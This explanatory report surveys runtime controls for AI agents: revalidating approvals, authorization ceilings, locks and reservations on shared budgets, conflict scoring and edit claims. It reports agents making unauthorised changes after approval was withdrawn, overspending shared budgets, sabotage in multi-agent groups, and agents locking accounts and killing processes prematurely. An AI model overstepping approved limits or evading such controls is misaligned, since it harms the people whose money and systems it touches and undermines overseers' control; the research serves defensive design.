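EBL-Core invalidates an approval if any of the recorded context changes. In the transfer example, this context includes the ledger's version, so an unrelated payment could invalidate the approval even if plenty of money remains. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that tracks only the facts behind each decision.

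In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The gate has recorded that the decision depended on the amount, so it cancels the permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. A change to the customer's phone number would leave the permission in place. If the estimate later returned to $4,800, the gate would still require a new decision.

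Just before the payment, the software that holds the payment key asks the gate whether the permission is still current. Bhadane and colleagues argue that this prevents an outdated approval from triggering an action, under four assumptions:

- Every covered action goes through the gate.
- Every relevant change reaches the gate's log before the action.
- Nobody alters the log, the earlier decisions or the stored policy versions.
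- No new event can slip in between the final check and the moment the software sends the action.

They tested the gate on 42 scripted cases, without a live model, and compared it with a system that checks each action only once.

| Result | Checked once | Checked again before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects, among 23 actions that the final facts ruled out | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
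| Harmless cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The gate identified all 15 approvals that had become invalid. It stopped 14 of the actions, but in the other case the facts changed after the software had sent the action, and someone had to compensate for the effect. The comparison favours the gate, because the other system could not recheck an approval. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary policy check just before the payment would catch many of the same changes. For the insurance claim, this check would detect that $7,200 is above the limit.

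Their gate adds to a policy check when the new facts still satisfy the policy but differ from what the approver considered. In the case it held unnecessarily, the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit. A company might want a new decision if a person had approved the exact amount, but consider it a waste of time if a rule had given the approval.

In a separate test with many irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change repeated 74 decisions and cancelled five permissions unnecessarily. The selective version did neither, but it relies on a complete list of the facts behind each decision. If a fact is missing from the list, the gate keeps an approval that should have lapsed.

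### When the agent itself changes

An agent can become a different system even when the action and the surrounding facts stay the same. An update may replace its model, or the agent may save text from a web page as a permanent instruction. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask when an existing authorization should remain valid after such a change.

Their grants have two limits. The first is a ceiling, B, which lists all the effects the user has authorised. The second is P, the part of B that the agent may use at a given time. When the software proposes a set of permissions, the agent gets only those that fall within the ceiling: P = (proposed permissions) ∩ B. The agent's permissions can be reduced freely, but expanding them requires evidence, such as a passed test. Only the user can raise the ceiling, so an agent can't gain unlimited authority by performing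 well on tests it may have influenced.

The second limit is a list of changes to the agent or its situation that the grant can survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the next action is below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang name six kinds of change to watch:

| Change | Example for the cost-cutting agent |
|---|---|
| Control of the agent | A new model or a new standing instruction |
| Capabilities | Access to another cloud service |
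| Delegation | A second agent takes over part of the task |
| Phase of the task | The agent moves from analysing costs to stopping servers |
| Trusted content | Text from a web page becomes a saved rule |
| Enforcement | Someone turns off the sandbox |

The phase of the task can matter even when the agent's software stays the same, because stopping a server has consequences that reading a usage report doesn't. Suspending the grant after every change would be safe but impractical, since the agent's memory may change many times a day. The user has to decide in advance which changes should suspend the grant.

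Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can produce effects beyond the user's ceiling. The proof requires every effect to go through an external monitor that the agent can't alter, and the monitor must not underestimate what an action will do. Any authority the agent passes to another agent must also stay below the ceiling. The proof doesn't cover whether the agent acts sensibly below the ceiling.

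They have not measured how often grants would lapse or how many of these interruptions would be unnecessary. The idea seems most useful for grants that last for days. An agent with a 15-minute credential for one termination has little time to change and little freedom to use the credential differently.

### What the extra protection costs

A builder has to write an adapter for each service to translate between the general contract and that service's own operations. Santos-Grueiro reports that CommitGate, which checks an approval against the exact action when it takes effect, uses the same 227 lines of decision code for several services. Three of these services each needed another 90 to 101 lines on top of a shared base, and connecting CommitGate to LangChain took 187 lines. These counts give only a rough idea of the work involved, since they come from test systems and leave out finding old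 keys, agreeing on rules and maintaining the adapters.

Speed is a smaller concern. The complete process, including issuing and using a single-use authorisation across two services, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. On average, CommitGate added less than a millisecond compared with building the same checks directly into the service. The built-in checks were equally safe, so a company that owns the service can use those and doesn't need a separate product.

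Some services can't enforce a narrow contract. AWS can limit a credential to one operation on one server, but the Railway tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit only where the caller can act. For such a service, the builder has to keep the broad token in a gateway that forwards only the approved request. This stops the agent from using the token for anything else, but a faulty gateway can still send an unapproved request, because the service accepts anything the token permits.

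Writing and maintaining the policies is the larger and more persistent burden, and OpenKedge leaves it to people. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, no widely used vocabulary describes a task's approved purpose in terms that services could enforce. A credential can therefore name a server to terminate, but the reason for terminating the server stays in the company's own policy system.

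Issuing one credential per task instead of one per action requires fewer approvals. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is practical for agents because their tasks arrive as text, from which software can work out the necessary permissions. It finds the approach feasible but describes work that remains before companies can deploy it. The cost-cutting agent could get an hour's permission to stop any server on a list, but a faulty function could still stop the wrong server on that list.

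That would often be acceptable for stopping servers, since someone can start them again. Terminations and capacity purchases justify a separate approval each time, because one wrong identifier or repeated request can cause an irreversible loss. For purchases, the builder should also add the exact amount and a single-use limit, which OpenKedge's three-part contract leaves out.

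## Keeping an approval valid while other agents act

A single-use approval for one exact purchase stops an agent from buying the same thing twice, but it doesn't help if two agents get separate approvals that rely on the same remaining money. In Peng's first and simplest example, a team may spend 10 credits in 24 hours and has already spent 9. One agent asks to send 1 credit from Alice's account, and another asks to send 1 from Bob's.

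| Step | What happens | Team's spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check on Alice's transfer finds 9 credits spent and allows it, since 9 + 1 is within the limit | 9 |
| 2 | The check on Bob's transfer also finds 9 credits spent and allows it | 9 |
| 3 | Alice's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | Bob's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both checks applied the right rule to the correct total. If Bob's check had run after step 3, it would have found 10 credits spent and refused. In this failure, which Peng calls stale authorization, the system acts on an approval after the facts that justified it have changed.

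Databases usually detect conflicts by checking for operations that change the same records, but these transfers debit different accounts. They conflict only because both affect the team's total. The application looked up that total in a separate step before either transfer began, so the database doesn't connect the lookup with the transfer that followed.

The same failure can occur when a person has to approve an action, because the approval may be stale by the time they give it. Suppose Alice's transfer needs a manager's consent, and Bob's transfer uses the last credit while the manager is deciding. If the system then makes Alice's transfer because the manager approved it, the team exceeds its budget.

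### The same race with live models

Peng's experiments use scripts instead of language models, but the race also occurs with language models. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 110 public reports and feature requests about uncontrolled spending by agents. In 11 of them, several sub-agents drew on one budget.

Khan reproduced the problem with three agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They shared a budget of 60 units, worth less than a tenth of a cent, and each made one model call that cost 23. Each agent checked the budget before its call but recorded the cost afterwards. All three passed the check before any had recorded a cost, so spending reached 69 in all 30 trials. When the software briefly locked the budget and set money aside before each call, no trial exceeded 60. The trials were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they don't show how often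 agents would overspend this way in practice.

Telling agents to check that an approval still holds helps with only some models. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or changed a condition partway through the task, in 36 runs per model. Without any notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A timely notice reduced these counts to 1 and 0. When the models instead had a tool for looking up whether the approval and conditions still held, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in almost every run and made 2 unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12 runs and made 22.

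Agent frameworks don't necessarily close the gap either. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's human-review component and the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents run an approved call without rereading the policy or the outside facts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tried rewriting prompts, monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls, and fusing such pairs into a single tool. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these defences together reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw only from 12% to 8%.

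### Policy-state serializability

The simplest way to avoid the race is to finish each request before checking the next. This would be slow, but it gives a standard for judging faster systems. Under policy-state serializability, requests may overlap, but the result must match that of handling them one at a time in some order. In that order, each decision must be correct for the facts as they stood immediately before its change.

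To write this formally, let S be the policy state, meaning all the shared facts that the rules can consult, such as a team's spending. For the request at position i in the order, Qᵢ looks up the facts that the rule needs, Pᵢ is the rule, and Eᵢ is the change. The decision dᵢ and the next state are:

dᵢ = Pᵢ(requestᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, requestᵢ))

Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, requestᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow", and Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ is "deny"

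A set of completed requests satisfies the definition if at least one ordering of those requests reproduces every decision, every change and the final state. If one request finished before another began, the ordering must also keep them in that sequence. Otherwise, an operator could excuse a bad decision by treating an earlier payment as if it came later.

In the budget example, S starts at 9. If Alice's transfer comes first, the total rises to 10 and the rule must deny Bob's. If Bob's comes first, the rule must deny Alice's. The system allowed both, and neither order could produce this result. Approving either transfer and denying the other would satisfy the definition.

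Policy-state serializability covers only facts that a rule depends on. Suppose an agent orders 40 spare parts because stock is low, and a delivery arrives before the order goes through. If no rule depends on the stock level, the unnecessary order still satisfies the definition.

In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu (2026) propose a stricter standard to cover such cases. Every value the agent worked from, including documents, policies and its own authority, must still be unchanged when the agent's change takes effect. Their prototype prevented all the faults they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per change. But this standard also rejects an order after a harmless update to any of those values, so they also define a weaker version that accepts new values if the order passes a fresh check against them.

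### How MasuGate protects shared facts

MasuGate, Peng's system, enforces policy-state serializability by giving shared facts names, called scopes. The research team's budget might have the scope `team-budget:research`. The people who run the payment service write a description of it, called a contract. The contract states that looking up the team's spending reads this scope and that a transfer reads and writes it.

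Policy authors write their rules separately and don't need to know about locks. For each transfer, MasuGate goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the requester, the action and the arguments, and works out which scopes the rule and the transfer use.
2. It locks those scopes.
3. It evaluates the rule against the current facts.
4. If the rule allows the transfer, MasuGate makes the payment and updates the team's total in one database transaction.
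5. It records the decision and the facts behind it, then releases the locks.

If Alice's transfer gets the lock, Bob's waits at step 2. Once Bob's transfer gets the lock, the rule counts the 10 credits already spent and denies it. A transfer by another team uses a different scope and can proceed in the meantime. The agent receives only the result, so it never holds an approval it could use later.

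Two requests conflict if one of them writes a scope that the other's rule reads, even if they change different records. A contract must therefore name enough scopes to cover every such conflict:

Rᵢᴾ ∪ Rᵢᴱ ∪ Wᵢᴱ ⊆ scopesᵢ

Here Rᵢᴾ is the set of scopes that the rule reads, and Rᵢᴱ and Wᵢᴱ are the sets that the change reads and writes. Peng proves that MasuGate guarantees policy-state serializability if every contract meets this condition, the rules contain no loops or unlimited lookups, and the system locks, reserves or rechecks overlapping scopes before it completes a decision. The proof orders approved requests by when their changes take effect. Any other change that could affect a request's rule shares a scope with that request, so it can't take effect between the request's check and the request's own change.

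Unnecessary scopes only cause some extra waiting, but a missing scope leaves the corresponding fact unprotected. The guarantee also fails if an administrator's script edits the budget table directly. MasuGate's policies end with "allow otherwise", so a forgotten rule lets an action through, whereas Cedar would deny it.

### Five ways to keep a decision valid

| Method | What the system does | Main drawback |
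|---|---|---|
| One global lock | Handles one request at a time, from check to change | Unrelated requests have to wait |
| Hand-written transaction | Runs the rule as part of the database code that makes the change | A new rule requires new trusted code |
| Rechecking | Evaluates the rule again when it makes the change | Another agent may have used the budget by then |
| Hold | Makes other requests that use the same scope wait | They wait even if the budget could cover them all |
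| Reservation | Sets aside the amount needed and leaves the rest available | It works only for quantities, such as money or stock |

Suppose a team has spent 6 of its 10 credits and a payment of 3 is waiting for approval. If the system reserves those 3 credits, 1 remains available. The system can then immediately allow another payment of 1 or deny a payment of 2. The reserved credits are spent if the manager approves the pending payment and become available again if the manager rejects it. Databases have used this technique, called escrow, since the 1980s.

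A hand-written transaction can be just as safe as MasuGate, but the two differ in who can change the rules. Peng made five changes to a budget policy, such as adding a limit for each agent or extending the period from 24 hours to seven days. These changes affected 22 lines of trusted code with hand-written transactions, compared with 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code with MasuGate.

Rechecking only whether a record has changed, as EBL-Core does with the ledger version, can cancel approvals that are still valid. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead recheck the conditions that justified the action. An approved £80 refund then stays valid if the refund limit falls from £100 to £90, but not if it falls to £50.

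Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often a system blocks safe changes if it checks only whether a record has changed. They scripted 16 kinds of infrastructure change, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and altered the data just before each change took effect. When the alteration was harmless, a check on the record's version number still blocked 80% of the changes, a check on a counter for the whole system blocked all of them, and a check on the conditions that mattered blocked none. None of the three checks let an unsafe change through, as long as the conditions described the danger.

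The condition check missed all five dangers that its conditions didn't cover. In one case, a program was about to delete a file while another was adding a reference to it in a different table. Zheng and colleagues added a condition that looked for references, but when the two operations overlapped, the program still deleted the file in all 100 trials because the new reference wasn't yet visible when the check ran. The deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first, as they do with a shared scope in MasuGate.

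Version checks have another weakness if the model supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models, and 4.9% of the decisions led to an unsafe change because a model had written a different number from the one it was given. When the software stored the number instead, there were no unsafe changes.

The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed, the agents retried after 48.2% of blocks. When the message named the failed condition and its current value, they retried after 1.6%. The software would have blocked these retries too, but the clearer message saves time and model calls.

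### How MasuGate performed

Peng tested the budget race on a larger scale, with 256 requests against a budget that could cover only 50. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Set-up | Committed | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then pay, with no coordination | 79.4 | 176.6 |
| Cedar, with the application supplying the team's total | 80.8 | 175.2 |
| One global lock | 50 | 206 |
| Hand-written transaction | 50 | 206 |
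| MasuGate, with transactions or reservations | 50 | 206 |

Cedar made correct decisions on the totals it received. The overspending happened because the application let other payments through between Cedar's decision and the payment it approved. A company that uses Cedar can prevent this by locking the budget from the start of the decision until the payment is complete.

The next test measured speed with 512 transfers, 32 simultaneous clients and 16 separate scopes. When the protected step contained no extra work, MasuGate completed 88.9 transfers per second, about the same as a hand-written transaction. One global lock was slightly faster, at about 102, because it required less bookkeeping. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, the global lock fell to 52.7 transfers per second, while MasuGate completed 86.4. MasuGate with reservations completed about 64, because it reserved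 money even though nothing was waiting for approval. Separate locks are therefore faster than a global lock when the protected step takes time and most requests concern different budgets.

The most realistic test simulated agents buying supplies. Each of 256 purchases had to stay within an agent's daily cost limit, a team's budget and the available stock. A 50-millisecond pause represented the agent's reasoning, and about a fifth of the purchases also waited one second for approval. Peng compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent. Databricks describes Omnigent as an open-source layer that adds shared policies, such as spending caps for each session, to agents like Claude Code and Codex.

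| System | Purchases committed | Valid purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate, with transactions | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| MasuGate, with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit because its built-in cost control checks the limit and charges the agent in one step before the pause, which works like a reservation. The toolkit also made its decisions on team budgets and stock before the pause, but nothing kept those decisions valid afterwards, so one team and one item ended up over their limits in every run. Omnigent exceeded all three kinds of limit.

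The toolkit's mixed result suggests that how each fact is protected matters more than which product is used. But the number of invalid purchases is a poor guide to normal use, because Peng directed half of the purchases to the same busy teams and items to provoke conflicts. Peng also chose how to connect the rival products to the database, and a company could add locks or reservations around those products' decisions.

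### While a person decides

A software check usually takes milliseconds, but a manager's approval may take hours, which gives other agents much more time to use up the budget. Peng first tested one transfer that was waiting for approval alongside 16 unrelated transfers and one that competed for the same budget. With rechecking, all the unrelated transfers went through, but the competing transfer used the budget and the approved one failed. Holds and reservations both kept the approval valid without delaying the unrelated transfers. MasuGate denied the competing transfer after about a second with a hold and immediately with a reservation.

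A larger version had 64 clients and up to 64 teams, and one transfer in ten waited a second for approval. The last two columns show the share of unrelated transfers that finished within that second.

| Method | Pending approvals lost | Unrelated work done, 8 teams | Unrelated work done, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock kept during the wait | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock released, then rechecking | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |
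| MasuGate with rechecking | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate with holds | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate with reservations | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

Rechecking never exceeded the budget, but it lost the approvals because competing agents had used the money by the time the person approved. This wastes reviewers' attention, which is already scarce because of approval fatigue. But the 100% loss rate comes from a test in which a competing agent always used the money first. A team with plenty of money left would lose far fewer approvals.

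Approvals can expire even without a deliberate competitor. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) reports simulations of five systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correctly approved actions were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later.

With 64 teams, less of the unrelated work finished under reservations than under rechecking. Peng attributes this to queues in the prototype and its database. The test counted only work completed within one second, so the backlog might well clear during a real review that lasts minutes or hours. A company with many simultaneous requests should still measure this delay before it relies on reservations.

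A reservation protects only the amount. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves an invoice payment, and the company then blocks the vendor. The money is still available, but the payment should not go ahead. The system therefore has to recheck the other facts when the approval arrives.

*Right to History* (2026) describes a system that combines the two methods. It reserves the cost when it requests a person's approval. If the person approves, it sends the action through the full set of checks again, with a marker that prevents it from reserving the cost twice. Fatmi's Faramesh system also evaluates the action again after a person approves it, treating the approval as a new fact, so approval alone never authorises the action.

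Reservations also need a time limit, or an unanswered request could tie up part of the budget indefinitely. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that run an agent's model and tools, and found that four of them wait for an answer with no time limit. The system in *Right to History* can treat a timeout as a rejection. Stopping an agent should also withdraw its open requests, so that a late approval has no effect.

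For approvals without a reservation, Shraga and colleagues estimate a safe lifetime from how close the system is to its limit and how fast it has been changing:

lifetime = min(maximum lifetime, distance to the limit ÷ recent change per step)

If a pending payment would leave 20 credits in the budget and other agents have been spending about 2 credits a minute, the approval would last 10 minutes. In the simulations, setting the time limit this way reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the improvement may come from refusing more actions. One unexpectedly large purchase could also still invalidate an approval before its time runs out.

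When an agent doesn't know the cost in advance, it has to reserve more than it expects to spend. In Khan's test, two model calls would together have cost 46 of the 60 units, but the software reserved 31 for each, so only one could run. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Fixed-price purchases reduce this problem. If the cost-cutting agent proposes a year of discounted capacity, the software can reserve the exact price while a manager decides, then check the latest usage figures before it pays.

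### When the service is outside the company

MasuGate, like Atomix, can't include most outside services, such as banks and airlines, in its transactions. Peng leaves this case to future work but outlines an approach in which the software reserves the money, records what it is about to do and sends the request with a retry key. It then uses or releases the reservation according to the result, or sets it apart if the result is unclear.

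*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) works out three conditions for this approach. The software must reserve the amount before it sends an instruction, the limit in the instruction must not exceed the reservation, and the outside service must never spend more than that limit. A builder can verify the first two conditions but has to rely on the service to meet the third.

After a lost reply, the software must also either release the reservation or count it as used. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent's runtime system, releases a reservation only when the operation is known never to have started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, it counts the full reserved amount as used. This may understate the remaining budget, but it prevents other agents from spending money that is already gone.

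Approval and payment can also belong to different services. In a design by Santos-Grueiro, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for one exact change, and the target service consumes it when making the change. If the owner withdraws approval before the change is made, it can still go through until the reservation expires. A short time limit reduces this risk, but stopping the change immediately requires a reservation that the owner can revoke or direct coordination between the two services.

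Zheng and colleagues measured what happens without such a link, when the software checks an outside authorization service and then writes to the database. When they forced the withdrawal of permission to fall between the check and the write, 9.1% of all decisions in the test led to an unsafe change. When permission changes arrived at random times, the rate never exceeded 0.5%, which may be acceptable for database changes that are easy to undo.

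Even for services inside the company, Peng tested only one implementation, built on a PostgreSQL database, with scripted requests. Scripts can produce the race without a language model, so they are a fair test of the locks and reservations. They don't show how often real agents compete for the same budget, or how often the people who write the contracts would forget a scope. A forgotten scope would allow the overspending that MasuGate is meant to prevent, and the system would report no error.

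## Settling conflicts between agents that change the same things

Locks and reservations keep a decision valid, but they don't settle which of two valid changes should stand. Suppose a shop's owner marks the shop open while an agent marks it closed. If a lock makes them take turns, both changes go through and the shop's status depends on which came last.

Agents don't reliably settle these conflicts themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, but do worse as peers without a clear hierarchy. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the experiments, describes agents that locked accounts and terminated processes before identifying the source of a conflict.

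Conflicts between agents raise three different questions:

| Problem | Example | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible changes to one object | An owner marks a shop open and an agent marks it closed | Whose change should stand? |
| Overlapping work on shared files | One coding agent changes the inputs of a function while another writes code that calls the old version | Do the changes work together? |
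| Authority passed between agents | An agent that may reset one customer's account gives the job to a sub-agent, which resets every account | Did the sub-agent stay within what the user approved? |

### How OpenKedge chooses between two proposals

OpenKedge compares competing proposals before any takes effect. It translates each one into facts that would hold afterwards, such as "the shop is open". Two proposals conflict if they concern overlapping resources and their facts can't all be true at once. A new phone number for the shop doesn't conflict with closing it, so both changes can proceed. The OpenKedge paper doesn't explain how software recognises that two facts are incompatible, so a builder has to define which facts are incompatible for each kind of object.

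OpenKedge gives each conflicting proposal a score:

priority = α × authority + β × trust

Authority depends on the role of the person or agent making the proposal. Trust is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects past performance. The company chooses the weights α and β. It also sets an age limit, so an outdated proposal can't displace a recent one with more authority. If the scores are equal, OpenKedge escalates the decision.

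Suppose the owner has authority 1.0 and trust 0.5, while the agent has authority 0.5 and trust 1.0. With both weights at 0.5, they tie:

- Owner: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- Agent: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.75

He and Yu also give a Cedar rule that protects an owner's edits. It forbids an agent from changing the shop's status if the owner changed it less than an hour ago and the agent's trust is below 0.8. A high priority score doesn't exempt the agent. The table shows what happens with different weights when the owner has just made an edit.

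| α | β | Agent's trust | Owner's score | Agent's score | Winner by score | Result with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie | Escalated |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Owner | Owner's change stands |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Agent | Agent's change stands, because its trust is at least 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Agent | Owner's change stands |

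After an hour, the rule no longer stops any agent from overriding the owner, even one with a trust score of 0.1. A builder can block all such overrides during that hour by deleting the condition on trust.

Escalation is also rarer than the example suggests, because it requires an exact tie. With equal weights and a trust score of 0.99, the agent would score 0.745 and lose without anyone reviewing the case. Escalating whenever the scores are close would be safer. The result also depends on the scale for authority, which He and Yu don't specify. If the company gave owners 10 points and agents 5, equal weights would produce scores of 5.25 and 3.0, and the agent would lose whatever its trust score.

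### What a trust score is worth

He and Yu call trust a continuously updated measure of performance but give no formula for updating it. The company could use the share of an agent's changes that reviewers judged correct. An agent with 16 correct changes out of 20 would then reach 0.8, enough to escape the owner-protection rule. With so few reviews, its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If the company instead counted a change as correct whenever nobody reversed it, an agent could gain trust just by winning conflicts.

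A good record is also weak evidence about an agent that has since changed. He and Yu expect attackers to take over some agents, and such an agent would keep its high score until someone noticed the damage. A new model under the same name would also keep the old model's score. A separate score for each kind of change an agent makes, reset whenever its model changes, would be easier to justify.

Even a well-founded score doesn't show that the winning change is right. In one of He and Yu's tests, a person proposed marking a shop "open" and an agent proposed "closed", and OpenKedge rejected the agent's proposal because the agent had lower authority. This confirms that the software follows its ranking, but the agent would have been right if a burst pipe had closed the shop since the person last checked.

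In another test, agents with equal authority competed to update the same measurement. He and Yu report that OpenKedge carried out the "most recent, highest-trust" proposal, but the most recent proposal could differ from the most trusted one. If both were within the age limit, the formula would choose the more trusted agent even if the other had a newer reading. For anything the software can measure, such as a server's load, it's better to take a new reading than to rank the agents. Authority is a better basis for decisions that belong to the owner, such as whether to open on a public holiday.

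Clear priorities can also help agents cooperate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared resources through their agents. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results when agents shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group food orders.

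### PatchBoard

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids some conflicts by limiting which parts of a shared document each agent can change. The document replaces conversation between agents and is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Agents read parts of it and propose changes, called patches.

At the start of a task, a model called the Architect writes a blueprint. The blueprint contains a schema for the document, the agents' roles, the parts that each role may read and write, and the events that start each role's work. A fixed program called the kernel checks the blueprint's structure. From then on, only the kernel can change the document.

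For example, one agent might add claims to the document while another verifies them. The verifier could submit this patch:

```
[
  { "op": "test", "path": "/claims/3/status", "value": "unverified" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/3/status", "value": "supported" }
]
```

The kernel checks the patch's format and whether the verifier may write to that path. It then applies the patch to a temporary copy and checks the result against the schema and any additional rules. If every check passes, it saves the whole patch. Otherwise, it leaves the document unchanged and logs the reason.

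The `test` line guards against outdated information by making the whole patch fail if another agent has changed the status in the meantime. But if two roles may write to the same field and neither uses a `test` line, a later valid patch replaces the earlier one. PatchBoard has no equivalent of OpenKedge's priority score.

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a table. Each system attempted 126 tasks five times with the same model, Qwen-plus.

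| System | Successful attempts, of 630 | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, with a supervisor and three sub-agents | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 |
| Flock, whose agents share typed records | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 |

Zhang and colleagues set up the rival systems themselves, and another LangGraph design might do better. Part of PatchBoard's advantage in success rate probably comes from keeping irrelevant text out of what agents read, rather than from handling conflicts. Removing the limits on what each agent reads lowered success about as much as removing the patches and schema, and the tightest reading limit they tested gave the best results.

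In a second, more direct test of protection, Zhang and colleagues introduced 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler forms of shared memory, and recorded how often the faults got into the shared record.

| Fault | Plain shared memory | Shared memory in JSON | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed data | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong location or data type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Write without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
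| False claim in a valid format | 70% | 66% | 43% |

A correct kernel should produce these zeros, since it checks for exactly those faults. The kernel can't determine whether a claim is true. In a separate test on 240 factual questions, PatchBoard was about as accurate as its rivals, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

The permissions also depend on a model, because the Architect writes them. The kernel can detect a rule that refers to a nonexistent field, but not one that gives a role too much access. A person should review the blueprint before work begins on an important task.

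### Reserving code before editing it

Coding agents often work on separate copies of a project and merge their changes later. Git can detect when two agents edited the same lines, but not when one agent's new code calls a function whose inputs the other has changed.

A shared list of claimed tasks can be enough to prevent conflicts when the work divides into separate tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox and Git branch and claimed tasks in a shared database. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) also finds that a shared record of coding agents' work reduces duplicate and conflicting changes.

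Such a list only helps agents that respect it. Claim Plane, described by Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, enforces the claims. Suppose an agent has to add a discount to an online shop:

1. The agent declares that it will edit the pricing file and may need to edit the tax file. The declaration applies to one exact version of the project.
2. Claim Plane reserves the pricing file but not the tax file. If another agent has a conflicting claim, one of them has to wait or change its plan. Two agents can edit the same file at once only if they declare separate sections, and Claim Plane later checks that they stayed within them.
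3. When the agent first tries to edit the tax file, Claim Plane attempts to reserve it. If another agent's claim conflicts, the edit fails.
4. If the agent tries to edit a file it never mentioned, Claim Plane blocks the edit.

An agent can also declare which code it relies on. If someone else changes that code, Claim Plane marks the agent's work as outdated until the agent updates its plan and gets it accepted again.

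Full enforcement requires a trusted program to make all edits on the agents' behalf. The program gives each new writer a higher number and rejects edits from writers with lower numbers, so an agent that resumes after a long delay can't overwrite its successor's work. If agents can write to the disk directly, Claim Plane can detect unauthorised edits before the merge but can't prevent them.

Nikolaev tested Claim Plane on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, a benchmark for cooperating coding agents. A pair passed only if both tasks succeeded.

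| Method | Pairs that passed | Pairs made to take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work in parallel | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Agents always take turns | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| Claim Plane, reserving every possible edit at the start | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Claim Plane, reserving possible edits when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 |

The perfect score is weak evidence for Claim Plane, because that version made every pair take turns, as did the method that passed four pairs, and the difference of two could be chance. The more flexible version let half the pairs start in parallel and granted all seven requests for extra files, but it blocked two undeclared edits and passed only three pairs. Nikolaev presents the results as a check that the mechanism works and warns against using them for comparisons. The test gave agents the locations of the correct edits and did not measure time saved.

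Some widely used coding tools don't enforce claims. *Claim Plane and Pre-Write Admission Control* (2026) describes coordination between agents in OpenAI's Codex as advisory and suggests checking each edit with a hook that runs after the tool. The hook could detect a conflicting edit, but only after the file has changed.

### When agents change different things

Reserving edits doesn't prevent every conflict. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a conflict on a live cluster between two agents that never changed the same object. Agent A had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of these services, using whatever version that service was running.

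1. Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed.
2. Agent B read the service's version, which was still faulty.
3. Agent B created the trial copy with the faulty version.
4. Agent A repaired the services on its list, which did not include the copy.

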